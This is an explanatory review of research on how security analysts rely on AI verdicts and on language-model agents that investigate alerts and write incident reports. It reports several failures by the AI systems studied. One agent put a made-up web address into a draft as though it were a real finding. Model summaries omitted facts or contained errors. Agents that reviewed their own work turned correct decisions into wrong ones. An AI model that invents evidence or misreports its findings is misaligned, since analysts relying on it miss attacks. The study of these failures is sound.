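Research on automation bias distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the automated aid didn't flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). An analyst who accepts a false "not malicious" verdict makes both errors at once, by following the agent's incorrect advice and missing an attack it didn't flag.

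The reasons for a "malicious" verdict are also easier to check than the reasons for a "harmless" one. In one explanation, the agent identified a fake DocuSign notice with a link to a domain that didn't belong to the company. An analyst can check that by looking at the link. An explanation for a harmless email mostly listed things the agent had not found, such as suspicious requests, attachments or signs of phishing. To check that, the analyst has to search the whole email again, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

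The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. For an analyst, accepting a "harmless" label usually takes one click, while rejecting the label may mean opening an investigation and explaining it to a colleague.

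The choice of emails may explain the asymmetry. The control group, which saw no verdicts, caught 83% of the attacks that the agent supposedly missed, so a wrong verdict could lower accuracy a lot. The harmless emails that the agent labelled "malicious" misled people about half the time even when no verdict was shown, which left less accuracy to lose. A fairer comparison would use attacks and harmless emails that analysts find equally difficult.

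Definite wording may add to the problem. In the experiments by Tariq and colleagues, participants accepted a language model's suggestions more readily when it sounded definite, whether or not the suggestions were right. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to treat every network event as potentially malicious unless there was convincing evidence otherwise, but it still called half of the attacks harmless.

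If analysts are worst at catching false "harmless" verdicts, designers should be careful about how they reduce false alarms. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles, calls missed attacks intolerable and advises designers to compete on low false-positive rates. A better model can reduce both kinds of mistake, but if a designer just raises the alert threshold, false alarms fall and false "harmless" verdicts increase.

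### Should the software close these emails itself?

The trial's author argues for auto-closing the emails that the agent judges harmless, so that analysts can concentrate on the ones it flags. Given the evidence that analysts miss the agent's mistakes, the author reasons that reviewing the "harmless" emails takes a lot of time and catches only some of the attacks among them.

The trial's results allow a rough test. Analysts who saw the verdicts recognised about 88% of attacks that the agent had flagged and 54% of those it had called harmless. Let r be the agent's recall. If analysts review everything, the share of attacks they catch is

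0.88r + 0.54(1 − r).

If the software closes everything it calls harmless, the second term becomes zero and the share of attacks caught is 0.88r. At a recall of 80%, full review catches about 81% of attacks and auto-closing catches about 70%. The table shows what happens to 10,000 attacks as the agent improves.

| Agent's recall | Caught with full review | Caught with auto-closing | Extra attacks missed |
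|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8,120 | 7,040 | 1,080 |
| 90% | 8,460 | 7,920 | 540 |
| 95% | 8,630 | 8,360 | 270 |
| 99% | 8,766 | 8,712 | 54 |

So the case for auto-closing is poor with a mediocre agent and much better with an excellent one. Whether catching the extra attacks is worth the analysts' time depends on how much a missed attack costs. Suppose a company receives 10,000 reported emails, of which 1,000 are malicious, and the agent has a recall of 95% and raises no false alarms. It labels 9,050 emails harmless, including 50 attacks. At $10 per review, checking all 9,050 costs $90,500 and catches 27 of the attacks, or about $3,350 for each one caught. With a recall of 99%, that rises to nearly $17,000. Either amount would be well worth paying if a missed attack cost $100,000, as in the earlier example, but not if the typical missed email cost a few hundred dollars and a password reset.

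The figures at the bottom of the table probably overstate the benefit of full review, because they are based on analysts still catching 54% of the agent's mistakes when those mistakes are very rare. Someone who has agreed with 500 "harmless" verdicts in a row may check the next one less carefully than an analyst in a 25-email experiment.

The control group, which worked without the agent, caught 83% of the attacks whose verdicts Microsoft had changed. If people working alone caught 83% of attacks in general, seeing the agent's verdicts would help them catch more only if its recall were above about 85%. Below that, they would save time but miss more attacks. The 83% comes from a few selected emails, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

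A buyer can't tell from the trial which row of the table applies. Microsoft measured the agent's own recall on only 11 malicious emails, and the agent caught all of them. An agent that misses 24% of attacks would catch 11 in a row about 5% of the time, so a true miss rate of up to about 24% is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. A SOC would need a far larger test, preferably on its own emails, before it let the agent close anything.

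### Other explanations for the missed attacks

Microsoft was testing its own product, so it had a commercial interest in the result. That is more reason to doubt the reported gains than the reported missed attacks, since a vendor has little incentive to show that its agent can mislead people.

The order of the queue could also explain the 46%. Analysts reached the emails that the agent called harmless after the ones it flagged, when they may have been tired or hurrying to finish. They may also have guessed that the later emails were safe. The control group had neither the verdicts nor the new order, so comparing it with the group that had both can't separate the two causes. The relevant comparison is with the 59 analysts who had only the reordered queue. If they also missed about 46% of these attacks, the order would be responsible, and if they missed about 17%, the verdicts and reasons would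 be.

Microsoft also had to borrow reasons for the changed verdicts, because the agent had never reached those verdicts. When a real agent makes a mistake, it may misread the evidence and explain its misreading convincingly. A borrowed reason may fit the email less well and so be easier to spot, or it could happen to be more persuasive than the reason the agent would have given.

The payment scheme may have encouraged analysts to accept the model's answers quickly. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless one, and the scheme multiplied their accuracy percentile by their speed percentile. The top tenth received $85, while most people who made an honest effort received $35. Someone in the 90th percentile for accuracy and the 40th for speed would have tied with someone in the 60th for both.

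Under that scoring, calling an email malicious earns more points on average only if the chance of an attack, p, is above 20%. (The expected score is 4p for "malicious" and 1 − p for "not malicious", and the two are equal at p = 0.2.) In the earlier cost example, a review was worthwhile at a chance of about 0.01%. Real SOCs also reward speed, so the scheme isn't unrealistic, but it gave missed attacks fairly little weight.

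### Students who disagreed more with AI

An experiment in the Netherlands seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more likely to reject advice when it appeared to come from an AI.

The participants were 57 master's students in computer science, some with a background in security and others in machine learning. Each read eight shortened reports on software flaws from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and rated the likelihood that attackers would exploit each flaw as medium or high. Each report came with a recommendation, which the researchers attributed in half of the cases to "A. Milliband", a human analyst with more than 15 years' experience, and in the other half to "HackHunter", an established algorithm with high accuracy scores.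 They also reversed half of the recommendations to contradict the centre's own rating.

The AI label multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 1.9 (a coefficient of 0.65, p = 0.001). For example, if 30% of students disagreed with the human expert, about 45% would disagree with the algorithm. Yet students' ratings of bias were statistically equivalent for the two sources, and rose only when students disagreed with the advice.

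Their distrust didn't clearly help them find mistakes. The odds of disagreement were about 1.4 times as high when the recommendation was reversed, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.071), and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a doubling. Students with some security experience had about half the odds of disagreeing, and the researchers found no sign that they were better at rejecting wrong recommendations. A SOC can't assume that distrustful or experienced staff will notice when the model is wrong.

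The study's design could exaggerate the effect of the label. In the plan for the first group of students, the algorithm's recommendations were all "high" and the human's were all "medium", so some of that group's apparent dislike of AI could be reluctance to rate a risk as high. The labels also compared a named, long-established expert with software whose accuracy the students could not check. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and call for experiments with professionals.

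None of the recommendations called a threat harmless. The choice between a medium and a high rating affects how soon a company fixes a flaw, but a reader who sees either rating knows there is something to worry about.

### Help with easy tasks and hard ones

How much a model's advice helps people also depends on the task. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave security exercises to two groups of master's students. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model.

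The largest difference came on an easy question about a legitimate email. Only 18% of the unaided students recognised that it wasn't phishing, compared with 88% of those who had a model. Some of the ten students with a model presumably skipped the question, since 88% isn't a possible score for ten people. In the phishing experiment by Tariq and colleagues, with 34 participants, a language model also helped mainly by reducing false alarms. People left to themselves can be too suspicious, so there is good reason to listen when a model calls something harmless, but a habit of accepting such verdicts fails when the model is wrong.

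Both groups did well on some of the hard questions. But when the students matched defences to threats, those with a model often recommended redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against attacks on previously unknown flaws, where it offers little protection. Several also got a question wrong where the correct defence was sharing threat intelligence. The researchers warn that fluent answers can hide a model's lack of understanding.

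This is consistent with automation bias but doesn't demonstrate it. Pekaric and colleagues didn't test the models alone, so a wrong answer could have come from the model or from the student. Students also chose when to use a model, and the researchers didn't assign them to groups at random.

The paper claims that resilient people benefit more from a model. Among the ten students who had a model, scores on a resilience questionnaire correlated strongly with accuracy (0.86), compared with 0.49 among students without one. However, the ten students' resilience scores had a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30, which is too little variation to justify choosing a SOC's analysts by resilience.

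### How people can distrust AI and still rely on it too much

Surveys and interviews with security staff also show reluctance to work closely with automation. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated and showed little desire for anything in between, a range that includes checking a model's verdict. Slavova and Zhauniarovich interviewed 15 analysts, data scientists and managers at a large financial organisation and found that available AI tools went unused, partly because people didn't trust them. Neither study measured how analysts respond to a wrong verdict.

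The Dutch and Microsoft results are compatible because the studies compare AI advice with different things. The Dutch students had advice in every case, from either an expert or an algorithm, while Microsoft's control group had none. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that analysts miss 17% of certain attacks when working alone, 46% when an AI calls them harmless and 60% when a senior colleague does. They would trust the AI less than the colleague but still rely on it far too much.

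The conditions also differed. The Dutch students had up to two hours for eight reports, and agreeing with a recommendation took no less effort than rejecting it. Microsoft's analysts could earn more by working faster, and accepting a "harmless" verdict was one way to do so. People may be less willing to look up evidence to check an AI's verdict than to disagree with the verdict once they have read the evidence.

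Early experience with a tool may also lead some people to rely on it more and others less. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) watched people in a simulated SOC triage a series of alerts with advice from an AI. Over time, some accepted its advice faster and checked it less. Others kept overriding it after an early mistake, even when its later advice was correct. Confident wording made both groups more likely to accept a recommendation.

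Malamas and Koutras attribute the split to whether the early advice was right or wrong. But they state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the early advice can't have differed between people. Perhaps only some of them noticed the mistake. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, and not all of them were professional analysts, so its account of how trust develops is better treated as a hypothesis.

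Distrust of a model and overreliance on it can both lead the same analyst to close an alert. Someone who has investigated hundreds of false alarms has good reason to doubt the model when it labels an upload malicious. When it labels the next upload harmless, the label matches what the analyst already expects, so there seems to be no reason to doubt it. Telling analysts to be more sceptical of AI could therefore backfire if they apply the advice mainly to alarms, because they would dismiss more alarms about real attacks and still accept the model's label when it wrongly marks an attack as harmless.

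## What changes when a language model investigates the alert and writes the report?

Microsoft's phishing agent gave analysts a verdict and a few lines explaining it. In some newer systems, a language model carries out the whole investigation and writes a report for the analyst. The analyst then has to judge whether the report's reasoning is sound and whether any evidence is missing. Missing evidence is harder to notice than unsound reasoning, because reports seldom list the searches that the model didn't run.

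### How an investigating agent works

An investigating agent is a language model connected to a SOC's search tools. The model reads the ticket (the SOC's record of an alert), writes down what information it needs next and requests a search. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the results, then the model either requests another search or writes its report. Researchers call this alternation of reasoning and tool use ReAct.

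For the two o'clock upload, an agent might work like this:

1. It takes the time and the two network addresses from the ticket.
2. It looks up the outside address in reputation services, which have no reports of malicious activity.
3. It searches the SIEM for earlier traffic between the two addresses and finds none.
4. It looks up the internal address, identifies the computer and finds that it belongs to the accounts office.
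5. It drafts a report that calls the upload "probably benign, consistent with a backup".

Every factual statement in this report could be true, but the report omits the login ten minutes before the upload because the agent never searched for logins. The agent also had no tool for reading the IT department's change records. An analyst working by hand might have skipped the same searches, as the interns at the commercial SOC often did, but could have remembered skipping them.

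The report's big advantage over a SHAP chart is that it contains evidence about the event. The Sandia analysts relied on that kind of evidence and mostly ignored explanations of the model.

### When the analyst still chose the evidence

With a chatbot, the analyst still does the investigating. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. As mentioned earlier, they used the model mainly to interpret commands and not to make decisions. GPT-4 couldn't search the internet or the SOC's systems, so the analysts had to find the evidence and paste it in.

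Ndichu and colleagues report that 22% of the queries were about writing or editing text. Singh and colleagues advise designers to offer evidence instead of recommendations. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, says analysts preferred this.

The set-up probably encouraged that preference. A chatbot that can't look up what else happened on a computer can't judge an alert well, so analysts had little reason to ask it for a verdict. The researchers classified the questions but didn't assess the answers, so the study doesn't show how often GPT-4's answers misled anyone. The participants were volunteers, and a few of them sent a large share of the queries.

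Most practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. That distinction is hard to maintain when an agent investigates the alert, because its report contains both the routine write-up and a judgement about the alert.

### A companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes what happened when analysts used an agent to investigate live alerts. Two doctoral students spent 14 months working as Tier 1 analysts at a large university's SOC, where most of the staff were students. The agent they built, called the Companion, followed the SOC's usual procedure. It ran on the university's own hardware, mostly with a fairly small open model, and could search the SOC's systems but not change anything in them.

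During the last four months, the more experienced analysts could use the Companion if they wanted to. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports analysts eventually filed. Their data cover 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100.

| What the analyst kept | Tickets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft's text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |
| The recommendation | 74 | 69% |

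On the other 34 tickets, the analyst replaced a proposed action, such as blocking an address, with a recommendation to do nothing, but usually kept the investigation that led to the proposal. So an analyst can find a draft useful and still disagree with its conclusion.

Analysts seldom reworked a draft in detail. They used 35 drafts almost word for word and wrote 10 reports independently. On 20 more tickets, they mainly just removed the recommendation. They could ask the Companion follow-up questions but sent it further messages on only 17 tickets. A few of those messages pointed out a step it had missed, such as checking Microsoft Defender, the SOC's security software.

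The published counts also make it possible to work out what analysts did with each kind of verdict:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | As uncertain | As malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts and made 34 of them less serious. They never overruled any of the 38 benign verdicts. Some of those may have been wrong without anyone noticing. If all 38 were correct, the study did not test the mistake that misled many of Microsoft's analysts, in which the model calls an attack harmless.

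In seven cases the Companion labeled an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The researchers consider only one of these a clear mistake by the Companion. In four others, incoming traffic matched a malicious pattern, but the firewall had already dropped it. The analysts may have used "benign" to mean that no further action was needed. Yang and colleagues would probably have counted some of these as failed attacks, so verdicts can differ partly because people define the labels differently.

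### The Cloudflare tunnels

Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from the same rule, which detects tunnels run by the internet services company Cloudflare. These tunnels let people reach a computer from outside its network without giving it a public address. Developers use them to share work in progress, and attackers use them to control infected machines. The web address looks much the same in both cases, with four ordinary words joined by hyphens.

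The Companion found each alert suspicious but couldn't determine whether it was an attack. The analysts knew that students at the university run their own devices and often set up tunnels. The researchers describe the Companion's uncertainty as "a missing prior, not a reasoning failure". As a made-up example, suppose attackers are behind 1 in 1,000 tunnels at the university but 1 in 10 at a bank where employees have no reason to use them. An agent that sees only the alert and the usual logs can't tell which figure applies, however well it reasons.

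Analysts could supply some of this knowledge. One told the Companion that every web address ending in the university's own domain was "not malicious". This would stop the Companion from flagging ordinary university sites, but it would also help an attacker who had taken over one of them.

The analysts' local knowledge was also about tunnels in general, not about who had set up a particular one. Fifteen benign closures are too few to establish that tunnels are safe. Even if someone had confirmed that all 15 were harmless, the true share of malicious tunnels could be as high as 18% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

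### Screenshots and verifiability

At first, the Companion reported the results of its searches in words. The results were correct, but analysts were reluctant to accept them, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand. Analysts normally attached screenshots to their own reports, so the researchers changed the software to take a screenshot of each source the Companion consulted.

The researchers used a text-similarity score to measure how much of a draft remained in the analyst's report. A report written from scratch typically scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and events as the draft. The median score was 50.0% before the screenshots and 96.7% afterwards. The first median comes from only three tickets and the second from 105, so comparing them can't establish how much the screenshots helped.

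There were few early tickets even though the Companion had been available for four weeks, whereas in the last four weeks analysts used it on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. This increase may reflect the value of screenshots, but analysts had also had time to get used to the Companion and customise its instructions, and the researchers had improved the default report layout in July. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the 105 later reports, which is better evidence that they found them useful.

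The researchers attribute the change to verifiability, which is how easily an analyst can check a claim against its source without redoing the work. If the Companion writes that a reputation service has no reports about an address, the analyst has to repeat the search to be sure the model didn't invent the result. A screenshot removes most of that work because separate software captures it directly from the source, and the Companion's model, which could produce only text, couldn't have invented it.

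A screenshot can still support a wrong conclusion. In the Companion's one clear mistake among the seven, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a visitor's public IP address. Some password-stealing malware uses the same service, so the alert linked to an example of that malware as background. The Companion looked up the example and wrote its report as though the malware were on the computer. A screenshot of the malware's entry would have been genuine but unrelated to this computer.

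Screenshots also can't show evidence from searches the agent never made. An analyst might find that all six screenshots in a report are accurate, while the evidence that matters is in a seventh system the agent didn't search.

### Why reuse doesn't show that a report was right

On one of the tunnel tickets, the Companion listed a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any search result. The address had the expected four-word form, so nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered it was made up only by asking where it came from.

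This was the only fabrication the researchers recorded in the 108 tickets. They see its discovery as a sign that analysts stayed alert, and it does show that at least one did. But a fabricated detail that copies the pattern in the alert is especially hard to spot. This one was found because someone asked a question, but analysts sent no follow-up messages on 91 of the tickets.

On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty and filed the alert as benign. This may have been reasonable when they had information the Companion lacked. But anyone who reads the ticket later will see a confident conclusion and no sign that the investigation left a question open.

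Nobody independently checked whether the final verdicts were correct. Analysts had read the Companion's reasoning before they decided, so their agreement doesn't show that it was correct. They also chose which tickets to give it, and may have avoided unusual ones. The 91% is therefore good evidence that the drafts were useful to these analysts, but not that the drafts were accurate.

Customised instructions make reuse even harder to interpret. The median similarity score was 98.2% when analysts had written the Companion's instructions themselves, compared with 69.8% under the original default. Some of this difference must come from format, since people are more likely to keep a report laid out the way they like. But the instructions also controlled the order of the searches and when they stopped. An analyst who habitually stops at the first harmless explanation could instruct the Companion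 to do the same, and would then find its reports very convincing.

The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30–50% of their time. They had no records of how long tickets took without it, so they relied on the analysts' own estimates. For two of the three, the median time per ticket with the Companion was consistent with a saving. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes, compared with their own estimates of 8 minutes for a routine ticket by hand and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The recorded times include interruptions, so they overstate the time spent working. By the end, one analyst said they no longer worked tickets without the Companion.

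### When a search finds nothing

On 12 tickets, the Companion's searches failed to identify a device, a user or the contents of some traffic, and the analyst filled in the missing information by hand. An agent that works alone has no analyst to supply that information.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested how language model agents investigate alerts. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through a SIEM and chose 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. Each agent received one alert at a time and had to decide what to search for. All the agents used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, but organised the work in five different ways. The simplest made up to three searches and then answered, while others searched for longer, took a majority vote over several investigations or reviewed their own conclusions.

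Every method missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The simplest one had the best F1 score, although it used the least computing. An agent was far more likely to dismiss an attack if none of its searches returned any records:

| Method | Attacks dismissed when searches found nothing | Attacks dismissed when at least one found something |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three searches, then an answer | 80.0% | 27.6% |
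| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| ReAct-style search with self-review | 96.2% | 37.6% |

A search that finds nothing is evidence that an alert is harmless only if a real attack would probably have left something for that search to find. Suppose the alert is about an upload, and the agent searches for earlier traffic to the same destination and finds none. That result would be the same whether the destination was a new backup provider or a thief's server. The search might also have found nothing because the agent searched the wrong hour, misspelled the computer's name or looked in a system that doesn't record the activity.

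Across the five methods, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18%) were attacks, the same share as in the whole sample. In this test, then, alerts dismissed for lack of records were as likely to be attacks as alerts picked at random. Yet an analyst who reads "no related activity found" in a finished report could easily take it as reassurance.

The five methods missed attacks 602 times in total. In 391 of those cases, the agent had found some records and dismissed the alert anyway, so empty searches don't explain most of the failures.

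Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. With one method, the agent changed 95 decisions on review, correcting 16 mistakes but turning 79 right answers into wrong ones. With another, it corrected 25 mistakes and turned 132 right answers into wrong ones. Most of the changes under the first method involved no new evidence, so the agent was mainly reinterpreting what it had already read. A report's statement that the agent "double-checked" its conclusion may therefore give analysts very little reason to trust it.

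### What AIDA changed

The researchers then designed AIDA, a system that divides the work among four roles. The Strategist decides what to search for and proposes a verdict. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, failed or came back empty. The Adversary looks for contradictions and missing evidence without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. The Judge decides the case or requests more evidence. To dismiss an alert, the Judge needs either positive evidence that it is harmless or a sufficiently complete investigation.

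The Strategist might propose that the upload was a backup. The Adversary could object that nobody had identified the program that sent the files, and the Judge could then request a search for it.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, while the best of the other methods missed 91. It raised only 12 false alarms. It made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the other methods put about the same effort into both. Each investigation took about 13 seconds and cost $0.11.

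The drop in missed attacks seems more likely to come from the way the Strategist searches than from the debate between the roles. The Strategist is designed to treat an empty result as an unanswered question unless the result supports a harmless explanation. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, it missed four when it worked alone, the same number as the full system. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a false alarm. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had called harmless, and with GPT-4.1 it never asked for a second round of evidence.

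The test was also easier than it looks. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Simply escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.989, compared with AIDA's 0.958. This would work much less well on a real network, where such errors are often harmless (a broken link can cause one). The researchers had also refined AIDA's prompts on 170 other alerts from the same four days, so the prompts may suit this particular attack.

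It is somewhat reassuring that AIDA, with the same prompts, caught 19 of 20 attack alerts on a second simulated network and raised two false alarms. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web page that the attacker had requested only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same incomplete evidence and agreed to dismiss the alert. An independent reviewer, whether a human or a model, is of limited use if they see only the evidence the first investigator collected.

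No analysts took part in the study, so it is still unknown whether people would use AIDA's record of evidence and objections to find its mistakes.

### A correct verdict with half the story

An agent can also reach the right verdict while leaving out most of what happened. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) use the term "alert parroting" for a report that restates the alert without finding anything new. At Amazon Web Services, they simulated 794 incidents in cloud systems, 475 of them attacks, and had security engineers list what a thorough investigation should find.

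Their agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks, but its reports contained only 41.9% of the findings that required looking beyond the alert. The 41.9% figure may be too high, because the paper's figures for the four types of attack range from 18.0% to 41.9%, and weighting them by the number of cases gives about 34%.

The missing findings may not affect triage, because the analyst escalates the alert either way, but they matter a lot for the response. If a report correctly includes the theft of an employee's password but omits the second account the thief created with it, the SOC may reset the password and leave the thief with access.

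Some of the omissions came from gaps in the available data rather than from the agent's reasoning. The agent did worst on attacks that ran malicious files, because the cloud service's activity log doesn't record which programs run on a machine. If a report lists its sources, an analyst who knows what each source leaves out can notice such a gap.

### Incident summaries at Google

Language models can omit important facts even when they have all the evidence. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised 50 closed investigations at Google from the analysts' notes on each incident, so it only had to write up what people had already found. The study involved 18 Google analysts, most with more than ten years' experience.

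In 211 comparisons, analysts preferred the original human summary 61% of the time. They noted that the model's summary omitted important details in 35% of the comparisons and contained factual errors in 42%, but they criticised the accuracy of the human summary in only 4%. One model summary implied that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, when the first stage had already run. A reader who believed that summary would underestimate how far the attack had got.

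The human summaries also had gaps. In 41% of the comparisons, analysts judged the model's version more complete in some way. Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the kinds of error are probably still worth looking for.

The results were better when analysts edited the model's drafts. Two other analysts each compared 75 edited summaries with the originals. They preferred the edited version in 77% of the 150 comparisons and the original in 11%. However, the originals were written on ordinary working days, while the edited versions came from an experiment in which participants knew that the summary was the whole task. Comparing the edited summaries with those that participants wrote from scratch in the same experiment would have been a fairer test of the model's contribution.

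Participants took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft and 310 seconds to write from scratch, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They found editing easier than starting again for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. They reported correcting at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts. Of the 13 participants who completed a survey, seven preferred working with the drafts. Five preferred working alone, mostly because checking the drafts' facts took effort.

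One participant valued writing summaries because "it forces me to zoom out of the details of a case". While writing, the analyst checked that they had answered the original questions and followed up every lead. If a model writes the report, the SOC saves the writing time but may lose that check. The university study can't show whether this happened, because nobody measured how thoroughly analysts reviewed the evidence before and after they got the Companion.

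### The Cloud Security Alliance trial

The strongest claims for agents that investigate alerts come from a randomised trial with 148 participants. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared people who used Dropzone AI's agent with people who investigated by hand. The alliance is an industry body. Dropzone, whose survey on uninvestigated alerts is cited earlier, is a member and supported the project. According to a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2025), the alliance's own researchers analysed the data, and Dropzone had no influence on the content.

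Everyone investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud and one about failed logins to Microsoft accounts. People with the agent finished 45% faster on the first and 61% faster on the second. Random assignment makes these differences more convincing than the time estimates from the university.

The accuracy results are less clear. The press release gives improvements of 22% and 29%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy of 97% with the agent and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second. Those are relative improvements of 13% and 5%, so the two sets of figures presumably measure different things. If the article's percentages are the shares of people who answered correctly, and the groups were about equal in size, the four-point difference on the second alert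 could easily be due to chance.

Report completeness scores fell by 16% from the first alert to the second for people with the agent, compared with 29% for people working by hand. The alliance interprets the smaller drop as resistance to fatigue, but there were only two alerts, and the second may have been harder to document.

Participants in both groups were about equally confident (3.6 to 3.7 out of 4), which Virtualization Review treats as evidence against overreliance. But someone who accepts a wrong report may feel just as confident as someone who accepts a correct one. The trial also used only escalated alerts, in which the human's job was to "validate a malicious finding". It therefore tested whether an agent helps people confirm and document an attack, but not how they respond when its report dismisses an attack as harmless.

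## Which arrangements help analysts catch the model's mistakes?

The simplest remedy is a warning. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the researchers told analysts at the start to treat the Companion's output as support for a decision, not as an authority. Every analyst got the same briefing, so the study can't show whether it helped. Other remedies change what analysts see, when they see it, or who else looks at the alert. Researchers have tested most of these on online workers, students or doctors, and hardly any on security analysts.

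### Deciding before seeing the verdict

The software can hide the model's verdict on an alert until the analyst has marked the alert "close" or "escalate". The analyst then has to look at the evidence first, and can't miss a disagreement with the model. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where it takes the form of checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

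*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test with AI advice. In this study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others answered first and could then revise their answer, others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

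| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Any of the three forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time with plain explanations and 67% with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing made people rely less on correct predictions.

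Whether a SOC would benefit from this tradeoff depends on which correct verdicts its analysts stop following. They could miss an attack if they reject a correct "malicious" verdict, whereas rejecting a correct "harmless" one only adds a few minutes of work.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for a first judgement over imposing a 30-second wait. Buçinca and colleagues also report that, across the whole task, forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. But both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

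Forcing has also failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors, cites a 2014 controlled trial in which forcing was ineffective against bias in medical diagnosis.

Recording a first judgement does not guarantee that people will stand by it. Participants in the drone experiment recorded one, but those with the chatbot kept only 11% of their right answers when the model was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets from medicine and other fields and found that people mostly kept their first answers. When they were right and the AI contradicted them, they kept their answer 80% of the time, but when they were wrong and the AI was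 right, they switched only 34% of the time.

Confidence may explain some of the variation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people solving reasoning puzzles adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% when they were most sure. Relying less on the AI when confident protects right answers only if confident people tend to be right, and among the 12 analysts at the European SOC, confidence didn't predict who could explain an alert.

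None of these experiments tested forcing on security analysts. The main drawback in a SOC would be the extra time it takes, so the SOC would probably have to reserve forcing for alerts on important machines. It would also have to hide the alert's rank, since placing an alert at the bottom of the queue in effect already labels it harmless.

### Evidence without a verdict, and evidence against it

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that cognitive forcing still gives people reasons only for the machine's recommendation. It proposes software that presents evidence on several hypotheses and recommends none. For the upload, the screen might list the steady transfer speed under "backup" and the login ten minutes earlier under "theft".

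Giving people evidence for and against each option, without a recommendation, has had disappointing results so far. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested this approach and found that decisions didn't improve significantly and participants made little use of the evidence. The closest test in security is ContextBuddy, where Singh and colleagues used this format for intrusion alerts. No condition included a verdict, so the study can't show whether leaving it out helps. The most relevant alerts in that study are the attacks that a model was likely to miss. Of the 13 participants, 11 judged such an attack correctly when they saw all the features, 12 when they saw selected features, and only 8 when they could switch between the two views.

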